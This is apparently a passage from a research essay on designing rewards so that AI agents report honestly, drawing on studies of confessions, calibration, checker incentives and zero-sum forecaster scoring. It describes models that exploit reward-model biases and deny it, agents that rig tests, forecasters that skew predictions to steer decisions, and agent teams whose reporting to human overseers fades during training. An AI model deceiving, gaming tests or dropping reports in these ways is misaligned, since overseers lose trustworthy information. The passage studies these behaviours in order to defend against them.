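| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards on separate tokens | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| The same method without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

Removing the separation made both accuracy and calibration worse. Ma and colleagues conclude that rewarding the two together creates a conflict between them, but their own results suggest that the conflict is smaller than they claim. The model trained for correctness alone scored 60.4% when it didn't have to state a confidence. Asking it to state one lowered accuracy by 3 points, and adding the Brier penalty lowered it by only 0.9 more.

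They also offer a proof that for an overconfident model, the update that improves accuracy works against the one that improves calibration. But they treat accuracy as fixed when working out how to reduce calibration error. Since an overconfident model can also become better calibrated by becoming more accurate, the conflict is less general than the proof suggests.

When Damani and colleagues applied the confidence reward only to certain tokens, their model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Ma and colleagues had better results with a restricted reward. On the 2024 AIME problems, their model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 91% of the time.

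### The parameters that both outputs share

Even when each reward applies only to its own tokens, both rewards update the same network. Training a model to admit gaps in its reports could therefore change how it does the work.

One of Ma and colleagues' comparisons gives some evidence that the reward for one output can affect another. When they removed the group average from the confidence target, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 58.7%. The change affected only the reward for the confidence tokens, which come after the answer. Unless the drop was due to chance, it must have come through the parameters that both outputs share.

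Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, prevent this by adding a small set of parameters, called an adapter, for the report. They switch the adapter on only after the model has answered, so training it can't change the answer. They trained it on written examples of honest reviews, but a designer could train it with a reward instead.

Dietz and colleagues tested the adapter on a 70-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in a reward model, such as a preference for mentioning countries' populations, and to deny doing so. When asked directly, this model never confessed. With the adapter on, it flagged 96.6% of the responses that exploited a bias and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the others. The adapter detected made-up statistics poorly unless its training included examples of them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model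 may invent a statistic without representing it as false, and so have nothing to confess.

### Honest reports about bad work

Even fully separate rewards don't change the agent's incentives for the work itself. An agent that earns most by rigging the tests will still rig them, then earn a further reward for admitting it. The full amnesty for admitted damage had the same weakness. Barak and colleagues accept that confessions report bad behaviour but don't prevent it. Confessions are still useful, because someone who knows that a test was rigged can reject the repair or correct the grader.

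Subtracting from the answer's reward when the model confesses brings back the incentive to deny, and penalises honest work if the reports are inaccurate. In a coding task, *hacktrace* (2026) compared a penalty equal to a multiple of the model's self-reported cheating score with one based on a trained detector. Even when the model had passed honestly, its self-reported score averaged 0.30, so with a multiplier of 2 it lost 0.6 on average. The detector's score for honest passes averaged only 0.007.

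On problems held out from training, the model cheated in about 1% of attempts under either penalty. Late in a longer run, it passed honestly in 16.8% of attempts with the self-report penalty and 21.5% with the detector. That difference could be chance, so it doesn't show that the self-report penalty reduces honest success. The experiment does show how much reward an honest model can lose.

### Dividing the work between agents

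A designer can also give different jobs to different agents. In their 1991 paper on teachers and builders, Holmstrom and Milgrom imagined an employer dividing many small tasks between two identical employees. They found that each task should be one person's responsibility, and that one employee should get the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the hardest. The employer can then strongly reward the first employee for measured results, because that employee has no unmeasured work to neglect.

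In the earlier two-task example, the best reward for the measured task gained only 0.167. If another agent does the unmeasured task, the cost of extra care on the measured one is just $\tfrac12 d_1^2$. The designer can then reward the measured task at its full value of 1 per unit, which gains 0.5 and leaves the other task at its unrewarded level.

For the billing bug, one agent could repair the code and be trained on whether it passes the hidden tests. A second agent could make the backups and write the closing message, and the designer would leave it out of the pass/fail training. The two agents also need separate parameters, since training a shared network to pass tests could change how it writes reports.

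Some decisions can't move to another agent. Whichever agent makes the repair has to choose between the hand edit and the script, so a reward for passing the tests still gives it an incentive to take risks with untested files. Another agent could inspect the plan and block the script, but its reward would need to reflect the damage the script could cause.

### What does a checker need?

An agent that checks someone else's work has no failure of its own to hide, but it knows less than the agent that did the work. To measure this gap, Dietz and colleagues gave the bias-exploiting model's responses to an ordinary version of the same base model, which flagged 46.1% of the bad ones, compared with 96.6% for the adapter. This is an especially hard test for an outsider, because the ordinary model had never learned the invented biases. A checker that reads a log to see whether an agent opened a file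 would have a much smaller disadvantage.

The adapter's advantage may come more from what the model learned in training than from the internal states left over from writing the answer. The best versions, with an overall accuracy of 96%, processed the whole conversation again with the adapter on, which slightly changed those states. Versions that used the exact original states had an overall accuracy of 85–87%.

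Like a separate checker, a separately trained confidence classifier doesn't change the agent's incentives, but both need a reward or training signal of their own. Suppose a checker earns 1 for correctly judging whether a worker read the invoice templates, and the worker's reports are false 5% of the time. Reading the log always shows whether a report is true, but it takes 3,000 tokens, and the checker loses 0.1 of its reward for every thousand tokens it uses.

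| False reports | Approve everything | Read the log | Extra penalty needed for approving a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.70 | more than 5 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.70 | more than 29 |

Without the extra penalty, the checker does best by approving everything without reading it. As the worker becomes more honest, the checker has less reason to look, so the designer has to raise the penalty. The designer must also find out the truth in at least some cases to apply the penalty.

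The checker must not share the worker's reward. If both earn 1 whenever the designer accepts a report, the checker gains by approving false reports. Separate rewards remove that incentive but don't prevent collusion between agents that have some other reason to cooperate.

### Forecasters that compete

The designer can also divide the work by having an agent forecast the result of each method, choosing a method, and giving the repair to someone else. A forecaster rewarded by a proper scoring rule can still give dishonest forecasts to influence the choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates this with an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, which we can apply to the coding job.

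Suppose the hand edit passes 50% of the time and the script 25%, and the forecaster earns the log score for whichever method the designer uses. If the forecaster reports both probabilities honestly, the designer picks the hand edit and the forecaster scores −0.69 on average. If it claims that the hand edit passes only 20% of the time, the designer picks the script and the forecaster scores −0.56 on average, because the script's outcome is easier to predict.

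Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and subtract the average score of the others from each one's score. If the designer chooses method $a$, forecaster $i$ states the probabilities $p_{i,a}$ for its outcomes, and the true probabilities are $q_a$, forecaster $i$ expects

$$s(p_{i,a}, q_a) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s(p_{j,a}, q_a)$$

where $s$ is the expected score under an ordinary proper scoring rule and $n$ is the number of forecasters. Choosing a more predictable method raises everyone's ordinary score equally, so nobody gains from it. The designer considers only the most favourable forecast for each method and picks the method that looks best.

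| What the forecasters state | Designer's choice | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | hand edit | 0 | 0 |
| A says 20% for the hand edit, B is honest | hand edit | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| A says 60% for the script, B is honest | script | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Both say 20% for the hand edit | script | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the designer picks the wrong method. But either forecaster could gain 0.22 by telling the truth about the hand edit, so the arrangement isn't stable. Hudson proves that when all the forecasters know the true probabilities, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning no forecaster can gain by changing its own report. The designer also gets the preferred method in every equilibrium. Under the basic rule, forecasters have a strict incentive to be honest only about the method the designer uses.

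This avoids the limit that Oesterheld and Conitzer found for a single expert. The reward doesn't have to include the designer's values, and the forecasters still have a strict incentive to report every feature of the chosen method's outcome honestly, including the chance of damage. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring of this kind can achieve this.

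Shared knowledge is a strong assumption, and Hudson lists relaxing it as future work. The forecasters also must not do the repair themselves, because one that did could predict failure, fail on purpose, and beat a rival that had predicted honestly.

Collusion is only a partial problem for the theory. The preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) extends the result to groups of forecasters that act together, using a rule that averages their forecasts. The scores add up to zero, so the forecasters can't all gain by colluding, but they needn't lose anything either, as the last row of the table shows. If two copies of one model both had some other incentive to get the designer to pick the script, the scores would not stop them from giving the same false forecast.

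Hudson tested zero-sum training with small neural networks that predicted which of eight outcomes would follow each of eight actions. Under ordinary training, the networks could score better by influencing which action the decision-maker chose. They became good at predicting the outcome of the chosen action but less accurate across all the actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum training, overall accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. These experiments didn't involve language models or agents that carry out long tasks.

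### Many agents with one reward

Using several agents doesn't separate incentives if they all share a reward. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams in which a chief executive agent could hire up to eight specialists. All the agents used the same 120-billion-parameter network, and every token any agent wrote got the same advantage, based on the team's total reward.

The teams learned to check each other's work more often, with peer reviews rising from 40% to 67% of episodes. Reporting to people outside the team changed differently. The researchers ran three scenarios 30 times each at ten points in the training.

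| Scenario | What they counted | Step 50 | In between | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents could take control from humans | episodes with a concern raised to a human overseer | 100% | at most 7% from step 100 | at most 7% |
| Other agents urge a cyberattack | episodes with a report to the evaluation team | 77% | 0–3% from step 150 | 0% |
| A company wants a doctored safety report signed | engineer agents that told the regulator | 68% | 36–38% at steps 165–170 | 53% |

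Reporting fell almost to zero in the first two scenarios and stayed there. In the safety-report scenario, it fell and then partly recovered, so it did not change significantly over the whole run. The agents still refused to take part in the harm. None took control or joined the attack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign at every point tested.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they emphasise that their experiments don't isolate the cause. Peer review can raise the team's score by catching errors, but reporting a problem to an outsider usually can't, and it takes time in episodes with a deadline. The researchers didn't train a comparable single agent, so reinforcement learning on these tasks in general could also have caused the decline. They plan to reward external reporting in future work. Training otherwise identical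 teams with and without that reward would show whether it preserves reporting and whether it leads agents to report problems that don't exist.
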